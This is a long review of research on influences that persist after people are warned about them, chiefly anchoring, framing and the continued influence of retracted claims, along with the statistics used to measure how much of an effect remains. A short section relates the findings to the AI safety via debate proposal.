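# Persuasion that persists after it is pointed out: anchoring, framing and fluency

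## What it means for an influence to survive being pointed out

Some influences on human judgment keep working after people have learned about them. Psychologists have documented this for arbitrary numbers, choices of wording, repeated sentences and claims that their source has since withdrawn. Arbitrary numbers are the simplest case. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) had students copy a four-digit ID number onto a questionnaire, judge whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians in the local phone book, and then estimate how many physicians there were. Some students had first read that the ID number might raise their estimates, along with a request not to let that happen. They still gave far higher estimates than students who had no ID number.

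### Arguments, and influences that contain no claim

An argument offers reasons for a conclusion, and a rebuttal can attack those reasons. Suppose a salesman tells a buyer that a car is a bargain because it has had only one owner. If the buyer checks the registration and finds four owners, the salesman's argument fails.

The ID number offers no reason for anything, and a student cannot refute it, because nobody claimed that it had any bearing on physicians. Psychologists call such a number an anchor, and they call its pull on the estimate the anchoring effect. Wording can work in a similar way. A surgeon who cites a 90% survival rate and one who cites a 10% death rate are stating the same fact, yet patients may choose differently depending on which they hear. This is a framing effect. People also tend to find a sentence truer if they have met it before (the illusory truth effect), and many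 psychologists trace this to processing fluency, the ease with which people read, hear or recall something. The order in which someone presents two options can also influence a choice. A critic who wants to undo any of these effects has no false premise to attack and can only describe to listeners what is happening in their own heads.

A correction can refute a false claim without removing all of its effect on people's reasoning. For example, people may hear that a warehouse fire began with paint cans and later learn that this was false. They may accept and remember the correction, but still mention the paint when asked why there was so much smoke. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

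Continuing to be influenced after a warning is clearly a mistake only when the influence has no bearing on the question. Wilson and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which estate agents valued a house after seeing its listing price, which the experimenters had set high or low. The agents' valuations followed the price. Sellers often base listing prices on an appraisal, so an agent who still uses the price after a warning may be reasoning well. This is why experimenters like numbers that they can present as random.

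### Three ways of pointing out

Pointing out an influence means telling a person about it, and experimenters do this in three ways.

In forewarning, the experimenter tells people about the bias before asking for their answer. The warning can come before people encounter the anchor, or between the anchor and the estimate. Wilson and colleagues tried several timings to see whether an earlier warning made the effect easier to avoid.

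Sometimes disclosure comes after the judgment, when a person learns what may have distorted their answer and gets a chance to revise it. Debriefing at the end of a psychology experiment is an example, and how specific it is seems to matter a good deal. According to *Debriefing works*, a general debriefing is typically not enough when an experiment has planted misinformation, and the experimenter has to debunk the particular false claim.

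Retraction corrects a claim, so it can't be used on an influence that makes no claim, such as an ID number used as an anchor. The retraction may come from the original source or from someone else, such as a fact-checker, and it may or may not include a reason. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that corrections generally reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, and that they work best when they explain in detail why the claim was wrong.

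Misinformation researchers instead classify interventions by timing alone. *Enhancing misinformation correction*, for instance, classes up-front warnings as "prebunking" and both later warnings and refutations as "debunking". That suits their purpose, but it gives two different things the same name. People given a late warning are told to distrust their own judgment, whereas people given a refutation are told that a statement was false.

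### Measuring what remains

To measure persistence, an experiment needs three groups. The control group makes the judgment without the influence. The unwarned group makes it with the influence and hears nothing about it. The warned group meets the same influence and also receives the warning, disclosure or retraction. The remaining share is the part of the effect that is left in the warned group:

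remaining share = (warned − control) ÷ (unwarned − control)

In an invented example, researchers ask people how many books a town library holds. The control group's average answer is 20,000. A second group first copies down a large arbitrary number and averages 30,000. A third group copies the same number, reads a warning about it and averages 26,000. The anchor raised the average by 10,000 books in the unwarned group and by 6,000 in the warned group, so the share of the effect remaining after the warning is 0.6.

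A share of 1 means that the warning changed nothing, and a share of 0 means that it removed the whole effect. A negative share means that people overcorrected, pushing their answers so far from the anchor that they ended up biased the other way. For example, the share would be −0.3 if the warned group had averaged 17,000. A share above 1 means that the warning increased the effect.

The measurement needs both comparison groups. Without the control group, researchers could not interpret a fall from 30,000 to 26,000, because 26,000 might be what people would have answered with no anchor. Without the unwarned group, they could see that warned people's answers were still 6,000 too high but not whether the warning had helped.

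Some influences have no natural control condition. For example, there may be no neutral way to describe a survival rate. Researchers then compare two opposed versions (two wordings, or a high and a low anchor) and measure how much of the gap between them remains among people who were warned.

The remaining share is sensitive to sampling error because it is a ratio of two differences, and each of the three averages used to compute it has some error. If every average in the library example could be off by 2,000 books, the true share could lie anywhere between 0.2 and 1. A share computed from one small experiment is unreliable, even when each average looks reasonably precise.

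### What a non-significant result leaves open

Researchers call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a study of a warning reports that the effect was "reduced", the warned group was closer to the control group than the unwarned group was, by a statistically significant margin. "Eliminated" means that the warned group's answers roughly matched the control group's. "Not significantly reduced" means only that the study could not distinguish the warned group from the unwarned one. This result does not show that the warning does nothing, though readers, and quite often the researchers themselves, draw that conclusion.

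Medical researchers have sometimes mistaken a failure to detect a difference for evidence that none exists. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, then concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. In another example, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had found a significant benefit, but the 24 trials taken together showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

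Studies of warnings are especially prone to this problem, because a partial reduction is harder to detect than the original effect. Suppose that the library experiment had 50 people in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting the anchor's pull of 10,000 books, and that the warning lowered the average by 4,000. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so an 80% chance of detecting this reduction would take a little over 300 people per group. With 50, about four in five such experiments would report no significant reduction, even though the warning had removed 40% of the anchor's effect.

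Many studies add a fourth group, which gets the warning but no anchor, to check whether the warning alone shifts answers. According to a derivation on the research-methods blog Data Colada, testing whether the warning shrinks the effect in this design takes twice as many people per group as finding the effect did, even if the warning eliminates the effect entirely. Keeping the original group size would lower the chance of detecting that change from 80% to 51%. If the warning reduces the effect by only 70%, the study needs four times as many people per group.

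Another common error is to conclude that a warning worked because the anchoring effect was significant among unwarned people but not among warned people. The two effects may be nearly the same size, with one just over the threshold for significance and the other just under it. Researchers need to test the difference between the two effects.

In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles from ten psychology journals, each of which discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of such articles treated the finding as a sign that there was no effect. Only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. Many published claims that a warning "had no effect" are therefore probably weaker than they sound.

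Researchers can support a claim of no effect, or of elimination, but they need a different test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain the usual one, equivalence testing. Researchers first decide what difference would be too small to matter; in the library example, they might choose 1,000 books either way. They then test whether the data rule out a true difference above the upper bound, and separately whether the data rule out one below the lower bound. If both tests succeed, they can conclude that any remaining difference is negligible. In practice, the 90% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, must fall entirely inside the bounds. Researchers would apply the test to the warned and control groups to show that a warning eliminated anchoring, and to the warned and unwarned groups to show that it did nothing. The choice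 of bounds is open to abuse, and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises researchers to fix them in advance.

### Study designs and effect sizes

The library experiment has a between-subjects design, in which researchers compare the averages of groups made up of different people. In a within-subjects design, the same people answer under both conditions, and researchers measure how much each person's answers change. This removes much of the noise that comes from some people guessing high and others low about everything. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) gives an example in which two sets of scores average 7.7 and 8.7. The one-point gap accounts for 26% of the relevant variation if the scores come from different people, and 71% if they come from the same people.

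Whether a warning appears to work can depend on the study's design. When Wilson and colleagues compared separate groups, no form of warning produced significantly lower estimates than no warning. But one group answered first, read the warning and then revised, and these students did lower their estimates significantly, though not by enough to remove the anchor's effect. Comparing each student's answers before and after the warning detected a change that comparing groups could not, but a person who answers, reads a warning and answers again can easily guess what the experimenter expects. Wilson and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain the result, since the answers were anonymous.

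Experiments also measure in different units, such as numbers of physicians, months in prison or ratings of truth on a six-point scale. To compare them, researchers calculate Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. If answers follow a bell curve and *d* is 0.5, a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower group about 64% of the time. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens calls these benchmarks arbitrary and notes that an intervention with a *d* of 0.1 could matter a great deal if it reliably lowered suicide rates. Hedges's *g* corrects *d* for small samples, where it runs slightly too high. With 20 people in total, a *d* of 0.50 becomes a *g* of 0.48, and with several hundred the two are practically identical.

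Standardized effects can mislead about persistence, because a warning may change the spread of answers as well as their average. Suppose a warning cuts an anchor's effect from 10,000 books to 6,000 and also reduces the standard deviation of the answers from 20,000 to 12,000. The *d* is 0.5 before and after, so the warning seems to have had no effect. Wilson and colleagues found large differences in spread between their groups in all five of their studies, so they ran their tests on the logarithms of the answers.

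### AI debate

The same question arises in AI safety research. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a human to check directly. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, who is a human in their version, decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has reason to look for flaws in its opponent's case, and exposing a single flaw is supposed to be enough. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the researchers regard as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope training will teach both systems that honesty is the best way to win. Some early support comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through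 Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), in which human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Irving and colleagues already worried that judges might cling to their prior beliefs, and they suggest instructing judges to punish misleading behaviour when the other debater reveals it. But an anchor or a slanted wording need not involve a lie. An honest debater who notices one has no lie to refute and can only point it out, which leaves the judge in much the same position as the students who had read the warning about their ID numbers.

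## How people try to correct a judgment they know to be biased

Warning someone about an influence does not remove it. They still have to correct their own answer, and this often goes wrong. In 1994, Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke gave an influential account of why. They defined mental contamination as an unwanted judgment, emotion or behaviour that results from mental processing a person is unconscious of or cannot control. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (2002), a chapter that updates their account, uses the example of Ms. Green, a partner in a law firm. She interviews Mr. Jones, a young African-American lawyer, finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him, but wonders whether his race influenced her. She knows her impression of him but cannot observe how she formed it.

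### Four conditions for undoing an influence

According to Wilson and Brekke, people can correct a biased judgment only if they are aware of the bias, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it.

Unlike Ms. Green, many people don't suspect that anything has influenced their judgment. In one experiment, Wilson and colleagues had students estimate the number of physicians and asked how much the ID number had affected their answers. Those who reported no effect, and so saw no reason to correct their estimates, still gave an average of 365, compared with 219 in the group that had no ID number.

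Some people know about an influence and don't mind it. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty, Wegener and White (1998) had students at Ohio State University read a speech by a man who had either praised the university or insulted it in comparison with his former employer, the rival University of Michigan. They asked some of the students not to let their feelings about him affect their opinion of his proposal. Midway through the experiment, Michigan's football team happened to beat a previously undefeated Ohio State. Students who took part after the match reported trying less hard to ignore their feelings than earlier students had, whether or not the researchers had asked them to, and the request had no effect on their opinions. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for a very strong dislike, perhaps because it seems justified to them.

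People who are warned about a bias typically learn that it exists and which way it shifts judgments, but rarely by how much. That would be difficult to tell them, because experimenters know the size of an effect only from comparing groups. In the library example from the previous section, the anchor added 10,000 books on average, but a person who guesses 30,000 cannot know what they would have guessed without it. Telling them the average effect would help only a little, since some people move much further than others. In one of Wilson and colleagues' experiments, the arbitrary number had no influence on students who knew a lot about the subject.

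Even when people know all this, they may lack the control to act on it. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, distinguish two ways of correcting a judgment. Ms. Green could recompute her judgment by setting her impression aside and judging Mr. Jones again from other evidence, such as his written work. This requires evidence that the influence has not affected. Otherwise she can only adjust, raising her rating of him by what seems the right amount, which requires some idea of the bias's direction and strength. Adjustment also changes only the answer she gives and not her underlying impression, so the bias could reappear the next time she makes a decision about him. Strack and colleagues could cite only preliminary, unpublished evidence that this happens.

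Correction can fail in many ways, so it is not surprising that experiments on awareness have had mixed results. Wilson and Brekke reviewed these experiments in a passage that the economics blog Econlib (2010) quotes at length. Making people aware of an influence eliminated it in some studies and had no effect in others. In other studies, people corrected too little or too much.

### Correcting by one's own theory of the bias

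Richard Petty and Duane Wegener developed the flexible correction model partly to account for such results. In their model, people who want to avoid bias first look for something that might be biasing them. If they find something, they recall or form a theory about the direction and size of its effect, then correct their judgment accordingly. Psychologists call this a naive theory because it is an ordinary person's belief about how their own mind works.

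People correct for the bias they think they have, which may differ from the one they actually have. Suppose the anchor in the library example adds 10,000 books to someone's estimate. If they think it added 4,000, they will subtract 4,000 and still be 6,000 too high. If they think it added 15,000, they will overcorrect and end up 5,000 too low. If they think it lowered their estimate, they will add books and make the error worse. And if the anchor had no effect on them, any correction will create a bias.

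People can also correct in either direction. Petty and Wegener (1993), in an earlier paper also titled *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, questioned the assumption that context always draws judgments towards itself and that people therefore always correct by moving away from it. Sometimes context pushes judgments away. A house may look small to a buyer who has just visited a mansion, and a buyer who realises this should revise their estimate of its size upwards, towards that of the mansion.

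The Ohio State experiments tested whether people would correct for their feelings about a speaker. In the first, 120 students read a speech proposing that all final-year students be required to pass a general exam before graduating. Among students given no instruction about bias, those who had read the friendly interview liked the proposal somewhat more than those who had read the insulting one, although the difference did not reach the usual threshold for significance. Among those asked to ignore their feelings, the difference reversed slightly, mostly because readers of the insulting interview liked the proposal more when given this instruction.

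Petty and colleagues also varied the quality of the arguments in the speech. Strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones, and the instruction did not change this. So the students who corrected for their feelings do not seem to have thought harder about the speech. Apparently, a person can also think hard about an argument without correcting for a bias.

The second experiment, with 56 students, tested this more directly. Some students had reason to read carefully, because the exam might apply to them the following year. Without an instruction to correct, the speaker's manners made little difference to these students, who rated the proposal 9.0 when he was friendly and 8.4 when he was insulting, on a scale from −16 to 16. When the researchers asked careful readers to ignore their feelings about him, they corrected for a bias they did not have, and the insulting speaker became the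 more persuasive of the two. With only about seven students in each condition, this result needs repeating on a larger scale.

Jurors can overcorrect too. *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (Wegener, Kerr and colleagues, 2000) applies the flexible correction model to the instructions that jurors receive. Strack and colleagues describe an earlier mock trial in which jurors who learned that a piece of incriminating evidence was invalid found the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never heard the evidence.

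The model can explain almost any result if researchers infer people's theories from their corrections, so they need to measure the theories separately. Petty and colleagues mention unpublished data of this kind. Students gave their views on how static noise affects listeners, and later heard a speech through static, with an instruction to correct for bias. The more strongly they believed that noise puts people off, the more favourably they rated the speech. In *The log in my eye*, a thesis on partisan political bias, Baker (2019) notes that researchers had rarely measured people's expectations of that bias directly.

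### Believing first and rejecting later

Another psychologist, Daniel Gilbert, argued in 1991 that the difficulty begins earlier, because people initially believe whatever they understand, and rejecting a claim is a second step that takes effort. In a 1993 experiment by Gilbert and two colleagues, people read crime reports in which the colour of the text marked some statements as false. Readers who had to do another task at the same time recommended longer prison sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse.

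In Gilbert's model, people can fail to correct a belief even if they know exactly what is wrong with it. A reader who knows that a statement is false doesn't have to estimate the direction or size of a bias, but may still lack the time or attention to finish rejecting the statement. The model therefore fits false claims better than arbitrary numbers, which aren't claims. Wilson and colleagues nevertheless see a resemblance, because in both cases something enters the mind automatically and people must work to undo it.

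According to Steinberg, a philosopher who writes on Spinoza, psychologists and others have been disputing Gilbert's "Spinozan" theory for several decades. An obvious objection is that people seem able to consider a claim without believing it, as when they read a multiple-choice question. The theory's defenders can reply that a belief lasting only a moment would be hard to notice.

### Overcorrection after a reminder

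Much of the early evidence for overcorrection comes from priming experiments, in which researchers expose people to an idea so that it comes to mind more easily when they later make a judgment. Strack and colleagues gave 83 students in Germany what looked like a hearing test. The students listened to ten tones and wrote down the word that came before each one. Half of the students got four words that meant something like "friendly" or "helpful", while the other half got four that meant "dishonourable". The students then spent some time picking out numbers divisible by seven.

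Next, half the students answered four questions about the hearing test, such as whether they could tell the tones apart and how many of the words were adjectives. The questions did not mention that the words might influence anything. Finally, all the students heard a story about Thomas, a research assistant with access to faculty offices, who passes exam questions to a friend at risk of failing. Thomas's behaviour is both helpful and dishonest.

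Students who had not answered the reminder questions liked Thomas more after writing down words related to friendliness than words related to dishonesty. Students who had answered the questions liked him more after the dishonesty words. In the table, higher scores are more favourable to Thomas. The last column gives the remaining share of the gap between the two word groups.

| Judgment of Thomas | No reminder, friendly words | No reminder, dishonest words | Reminder, friendly words | Reminder, dishonest words | Remaining share |
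|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability (1–9) | 6.10 | 4.95 | 5.60 | 6.95 | −1.2 |
| Dishonest or helpful (1–9) | 6.15 | 4.60 | 5.65 | 6.91 | −0.8 |
| Description in own words (1–5) | 2.87 | 1.85 | 2.55 | 2.57 | 0.0 |

The negative shares show that the reminder reversed the effect on both rating scales, but in the students' own descriptions of Thomas it only removed the effect. Strack and colleagues had not predicted the reversal. They thought the most plausible explanation was that students noticed a possible influence and deliberately overcompensated for it. The students who had written down the dishonest words changed their ratings more than those who had written down the friendly ones, just as the Ohio State students corrected mainly for the insulting speaker. One possible reason is that people expect others to be fairly likeable, so a bad impression seems more in need of correction than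 a good one.

The experiment had only about 20 students in each group, and later work casts doubt on half of its result, the shift towards the primed words. In the best-known priming experiment of this type, Srull and Wyer (1979) had people unscramble sentences, many of them about hostile acts, and then rate a man who behaved ambiguously. People who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. When 26 laboratories repeated the experiment for a *Registered Replication Report* (2018), the difference was 0.08 points.

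Some researchers thought that the 2018 project might have missed the effect because students took part in crowded lecture halls. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, therefore tried again in quiet laboratories at 29 sites. They found a *d* of 0.09 in a close replication with 2,123 people, and 0.05 in a version with 2,579 people for which each laboratory wrote its own materials. Neither differed significantly from zero. The upper limits of the confidence intervals were only 0.22 and 0.15, so any effect of this procedure is probably small. By comparison, the test statistics that Strack and colleagues report imply a *d* of roughly 0.7 for their unreminded students.

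These replications did not test the reversal, because they used hostile sentences instead of words about friendliness or dishonesty and did not include a reminder. The reversal could be real even if the words had hardly any effect, since under the flexible correction model people can correct for an influence that was never there. But an unpredicted result from 20 students per group is weak evidence. The mock trial and the insulting speaker are better examples of overcorrection in one respect, because neither depends on priming people without their noticing.

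### Why people correct too little for numbers

With numbers, people usually make the opposite error and correct too little, as the students did when their estimates stayed too close to the ID number despite a warning. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people hold different naive theories about words and numbers. Someone who remembers writing down "dishonourable" can easily believe that it affected their view of Thomas, and so corrects strongly. The same person finds it absurd that an ID number could change their estimate of how many physicians there are, and so corrects little or not at all. The students' reports fit this explanation, since most said that the anchor had little or no influence on them. Wilson and colleagues add a third case, in which people compare their own performance with someone else's. People know that they make such comparisons unfairly, and in experiments by Gilbert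 and colleagues they corrected adequately when they realised that a comparison was irrelevant, if they were motivated and had attention to spare.

Wilson and colleagues call this explanation speculative. Nobody had asked Strack's students for their theories about words, so one side of the comparison is a guess. The failed replications also suggest a simpler explanation. If a few words have almost no effect on people, even a modest correction will be too large, while the same correction will be too small for a strong anchor. People could then overcorrect for words and undercorrect for numbers without having different theories about them.

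### The bias blind spot

A warning can also fail because people apply it to everyone except themselves. In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot. When they described common biases to people and asked how much each one affected themselves and others, people tended to rate themselves as less biased than the average person. In another study, the researchers asked people to rate their own qualities, then told them that most people rate themselves too favourably. Most of those who had rated themselves above average still said their ratings were accurate.

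Wilson and colleagues had found the same pattern with anchors. On a scale where 5 meant "no effect", students rated the anchor's influence on their own estimates at 5.23 and on other people's at 5.53. Students who read the warning late, after comparing the ID number with the number of physicians or after giving a first estimate, rated the influence on others at about 6. None of the warnings significantly changed how much influence students reported on themselves.

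A warning can teach people that a bias exists without convincing them that they have it, and in the flexible correction model people correct only for biases they think they have. One likely reason they remain unconvinced is that people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves partly by introspection, which doesn't reveal unconscious influences. Trying to be accurate may strengthen people's belief that they are less biased than others. Wilson and colleagues offered students a prize for the most accurate estimate of the number of physicians. These students thought the anchor had influenced them less than it influenced other people, but it affected them as much as it affected students with no prize at stake on that question.

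## Anchoring under warnings, payment and openly random numbers

The best-known anchoring experiment used a number that appeared random. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked for an exact estimate. They had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. People who saw a 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who saw a 65 gave a median of 45%. The anchors differed by 55 points and the median estimates by 20, so each extra point on the wheel raised the estimate by about 0.36 points. Offering to pay people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

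Most later experiments use the same two steps, in which people compare a quantity with the anchor and then estimate it. Whether a warning can help depends on how the anchor affects the estimate, and psychologists still disagree about that.

### How the number gets into the estimate

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust towards a more reasonable answer, but stop too early. George Quattrone and colleagues suggested that people stop as soon as they reach a value that seems plausible. Someone who believes that African countries make up between 25% and 45% of the UN would stop at 45% when coming down from 65%, and at 25% when coming up from 10%. Other researchers think that people stop because adjusting takes effort. If so, warnings and payment for accuracy should both help by making people adjust further. If people instead stop at the edge of a plausible range,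 a warning has to persuade them to abandon an answer that already seems reasonable.

In *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, Chapman and Johnson (2000) reviewed the first 25 years of anchoring research and doubted that adjustment was the main cause of anchoring. One of their reasons was an experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), who first asked a group to estimate quantities such as the height of Mount Everest without an anchor. They set the high anchor at a value that only 15% of this group had exceeded. When a second group judged whether the true height was above or below that anchor, far more than 15% said above. The anchor had influenced people during the comparison, before they began to work out an estimate.

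A recent test also went against the adjustment theory. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), Röseler, Incerti and colleagues turned the theory into a formal model, which predicts that people with less time to adjust will end up closer to the anchor. They could not confirm this in four studies with 898 people. They recommend discarding the current version of the model, although they still think some form of adjustment theory is the most promising way forward.

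Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler think the anchor affects what people remember. In their theory, selective accessibility, someone asked whether a river is longer than 4,000 km looks for reasons why it might be about that long, and those reasons are then the first to come to mind when they estimate its length. In one experiment, Mussweiler and Strack asked people whether the average annual temperature in Germany was higher or lower than 5°C, or than 20°C. People who had considered 5°C were then quicker to recognise words such as "snow", and people who had considered 20°C were quicker with words such as "sun".

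If this theory is right, a warning should do little. The facts that come to mind may all be true, but they are a one-sided selection, and a warned person who ignores the anchor and thinks again will still be working from them. Bringing the missing facts to mind should help more, for example by considering the opposite, which means listing reasons why the anchor might be wrong. However, Harris and colleagues (2019) reported that they failed to replicate one of the theory's key results.

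Kahneman and Knetsch (1993) proposed a simpler process, which other psychologists call numeric priming. When people look for an answer, they consider any number still in short-term memory, wherever it came from. Kahneman and Knetsch asked some Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 to clean up some lakes and protect the fish, and asked others about $200. When asked how much the average resident would contribute, people said $14 after the low number and $36 after the high one. Other residents instead estimated what percentage of people would pay $100. They said 24% after the low number and 29% after the high one, which Kahneman and Knetsch did not count as an anchoring effect. Reasons for valuing the lakes should have influenced both kinds of answer, but a dollar figure in memory could be used only for an answer in dollars.

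Wilson and colleagues also tested whether a number can act as an anchor when people aren't asked to compare it with anything. Of 549 students, some only checked the colour of the ink their ID number was written in. This had a small effect on their estimates of the number of physicians (*d* of roughly 0.3), while comparing the ID number with the number of physicians had a larger one (about 1.1). In another study, students who copied out 35 numbers for a supposed handwriting survey gave higher estimates of how many of their fellow students would develop cancer, but students who copied out seven did not.

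Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the effects of numbers that people merely happen to see. David Shanks and colleagues (2020) concluded from new experiments and a meta-analysis that these effects are doubtful, and *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a post on the Replication Index blog, reached the same conclusion. If priming does play a part, a warning cannot stop the number from coming to mind, although it might persuade people to reject it.

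Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon (2012) argue that an anchor can distort how people use a scale without changing their beliefs. After thinking about a 30-kilogram dog, someone may feel that 500 kilograms is enormous, and so give a lower number for a giraffe while still imagining the same giraffe. A warning would presumably do little for this person, because they have no mistaken belief to find and cannot tell how far their sense of the numbers has shifted. Asking for the answer in different units might work better.

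### Warning people about an ID number

Wilson and colleagues' fifth study varied what a warning contained and when people read it. The researchers randomly assigned 408 students, all of whom said they knew little about the subject, to nine groups of about 45. The task was again to estimate the number of physicians. The control group had no ID number. The other eight groups had one close to 1,930, and one of these eight read no warning.

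The other seven groups read that a number in a person's head can influence later answers, and that they should be careful not to let this happen. One group's warning did not mention the direction of the influence. Another group read, falsely, that large numbers make people's estimates too low. The remaining five read, correctly, that large numbers make estimates too high. One of these five read this as a general point at the start. The other four also read that the ID number itself might affect their answers. Each of these four read the warning at a different point, either at the start, after copying the number, after making the comparison, or after giving an estimate, which they could then revise.

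Every anchored group gave significantly higher estimates than the control group, and no two anchored groups differed significantly from each other. The table shows the remaining share for four of the warned groups. The unwarned average of 745 comes from the students who read the warning only after estimating.

| What students had read before estimating | When they read it | Average estimate | Remaining share |
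|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and no ID number (control) | – | 219 | – |
| Nothing yet | – | 745 | 1 |
| Large numbers raise estimates | Before the ID number | 487 | 0.51 |
| This ID number may raise your estimates | Before the ID number | 539 | 0.61 |
| This ID number may raise your estimates | After copying it, before the comparison | 501 | 0.54 |
| Large numbers lower estimates (false) | Before the ID number | 641 | 0.80 |

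Taken at face value, a correct warning removed between 39% and 49% of the anchor's effect. These figures are rough because the 745 is the average of a single group of 45 students, and a few very high guesses in that group would make every warning look more effective than it was.

The shares also depend on the scale. The table gives averages of the raw answers, but Wilson and colleagues ran their tests on logarithms. Using the logarithms of these averages gives shares of 0.65 to 0.74 for the correct warnings. This is only approximate, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms, but it suggests that the warnings may have removed closer to a third of the effect than a half.

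The direction of the warning seems to have mattered. Wilson and colleagues found that the false warning led to significantly higher estimates than the correct warnings given to three groups in the table, as the flexible correction model predicts. But if the students had fully believed the false warning, their average should have been above 745, and it was 641. Perhaps any warning makes people a little more cautious about large numbers, or perhaps the difference is noise.

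Wilson and colleagues concluded that the warnings had been unsuccessful, which is fair if success means removing the effect. Chapman and Johnson went further in their review, writing, "Making participants aware of the anchor's effect does not decrease anchoring", and citing this study and an unpublished one by Quattrone and colleagues. They treated a failure to detect a reduction as evidence that there was none, a mistake that Murphy and colleagues found to be common in psychology journals. Wilson and colleagues had 45 students in each group and used a test strict enough to allow for comparisons among nine groups, so they could easily have failed to detect a warning that removed a third of the effect.

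### Paying people to be accurate

People may also fail to correct for an anchor because they don't care enough about the answer. Wilson and colleagues offered a prize for accuracy, and it did not reduce the anchor's effect. But the test was weak, because only 22 of the 58 students saw an anchor and the single $50 prize came to less than a dollar per competitor. The prize raised estimates with or without an anchor, perhaps because students thought longer and decided that their first guesses were too low.

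Other early studies also gave little evidence that payment reduces anchoring. Chapman and Johnson counted three in which it did not, including Wilson and colleagues' and Tversky and Kahneman's. In a fourth, by Wright and Anderson (1989), the reduction was not quite statistically significant, and the experimenters had also publicly posted people's accuracy scores.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), tested economists' long-held suspicion that biases would disappear if enough money were at stake. They recruited 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer very large sums. Each student worked on one of four biases, including anchoring, for no bonus, and then on a different one for a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130). The larger bonus was slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

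For the anchoring questions, the experimenters made sure students could see that the anchor was arbitrary. Students entered the last digit of their phone number. If it was 4 or lower, their anchor was the first two digits of their birth year (19 or 20). Otherwise, it was 100 minus those digits (81 or 80). They then answered questions whose correct answers lay between 0 and 100, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. For each question, they first compared the answer with the anchor and then estimated it. To win the bonus, a student had to come within 2 of the correct answer.

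Each extra point of anchor raised the estimate by 0.49 points with the small bonus, 0.51 with the large bonus and 0.49 with no bonus. At 0.49, a student with an anchor of 80 would answer about 30 points higher than one with an anchor of 19. The anchor's effect under the large bonus was about 1.03 times its effect under the small one. The margin of error on that ratio runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.35, so the study cannot rule out a modest benefit, but it does rule out a month's income removing most of the effect.

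The students offered the larger bonus did try harder, spending 24% longer on the anchoring questions than those offered the small one. This counts against the theory that people adjust too little because they are saving effort, and Enke and colleagues consider their result a direct refutation of a 2018 model in which anchoring comes from people's sensible use of limited time. Before seeing the results, 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students predicted that performance across all the tasks would improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. Their predictions about anchoring were among the least accurate.

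Every student did the unpaid questions first, so the comparison with no bonus was not randomised, although the comparison between the two bonuses was. The experiment also tested payment without a warning, since Enke and colleagues did not tell students that the anchor might affect them. In Wilson and Brekke's terms, a bonus motivates people to correct a bias but does not make them aware of it.

### Anchors that people think of themselves

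Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich suggested a way to reconcile the adjustment theory with these negative results by distinguishing anchors that an experimenter supplies from anchors that people generate themselves. Someone asked at what temperature vodka freezes, for example, may start from the freezing point of water, realise that this is too high and adjust downwards. In *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), they argued that people adjust effortfully only from their own anchors, and that a supplied anchor instead brings supporting information to mind. Warnings and payments should therefore help with self-generated anchors but not with supplied ones. Epley and Gilovich reported two experiments that confirmed both predictions.

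The finding that warnings increase adjustment from self-generated anchors has not been replicated. Epley and Gilovich's study had 48 participants, recruited at a railway station in Boston. In *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, Smith and Norris report preregistered replications with 599 people in three samples: students online, students in a laboratory and local residents. The warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, made no difference in another and reduced it in the third. Over all three samples, it had no effect.

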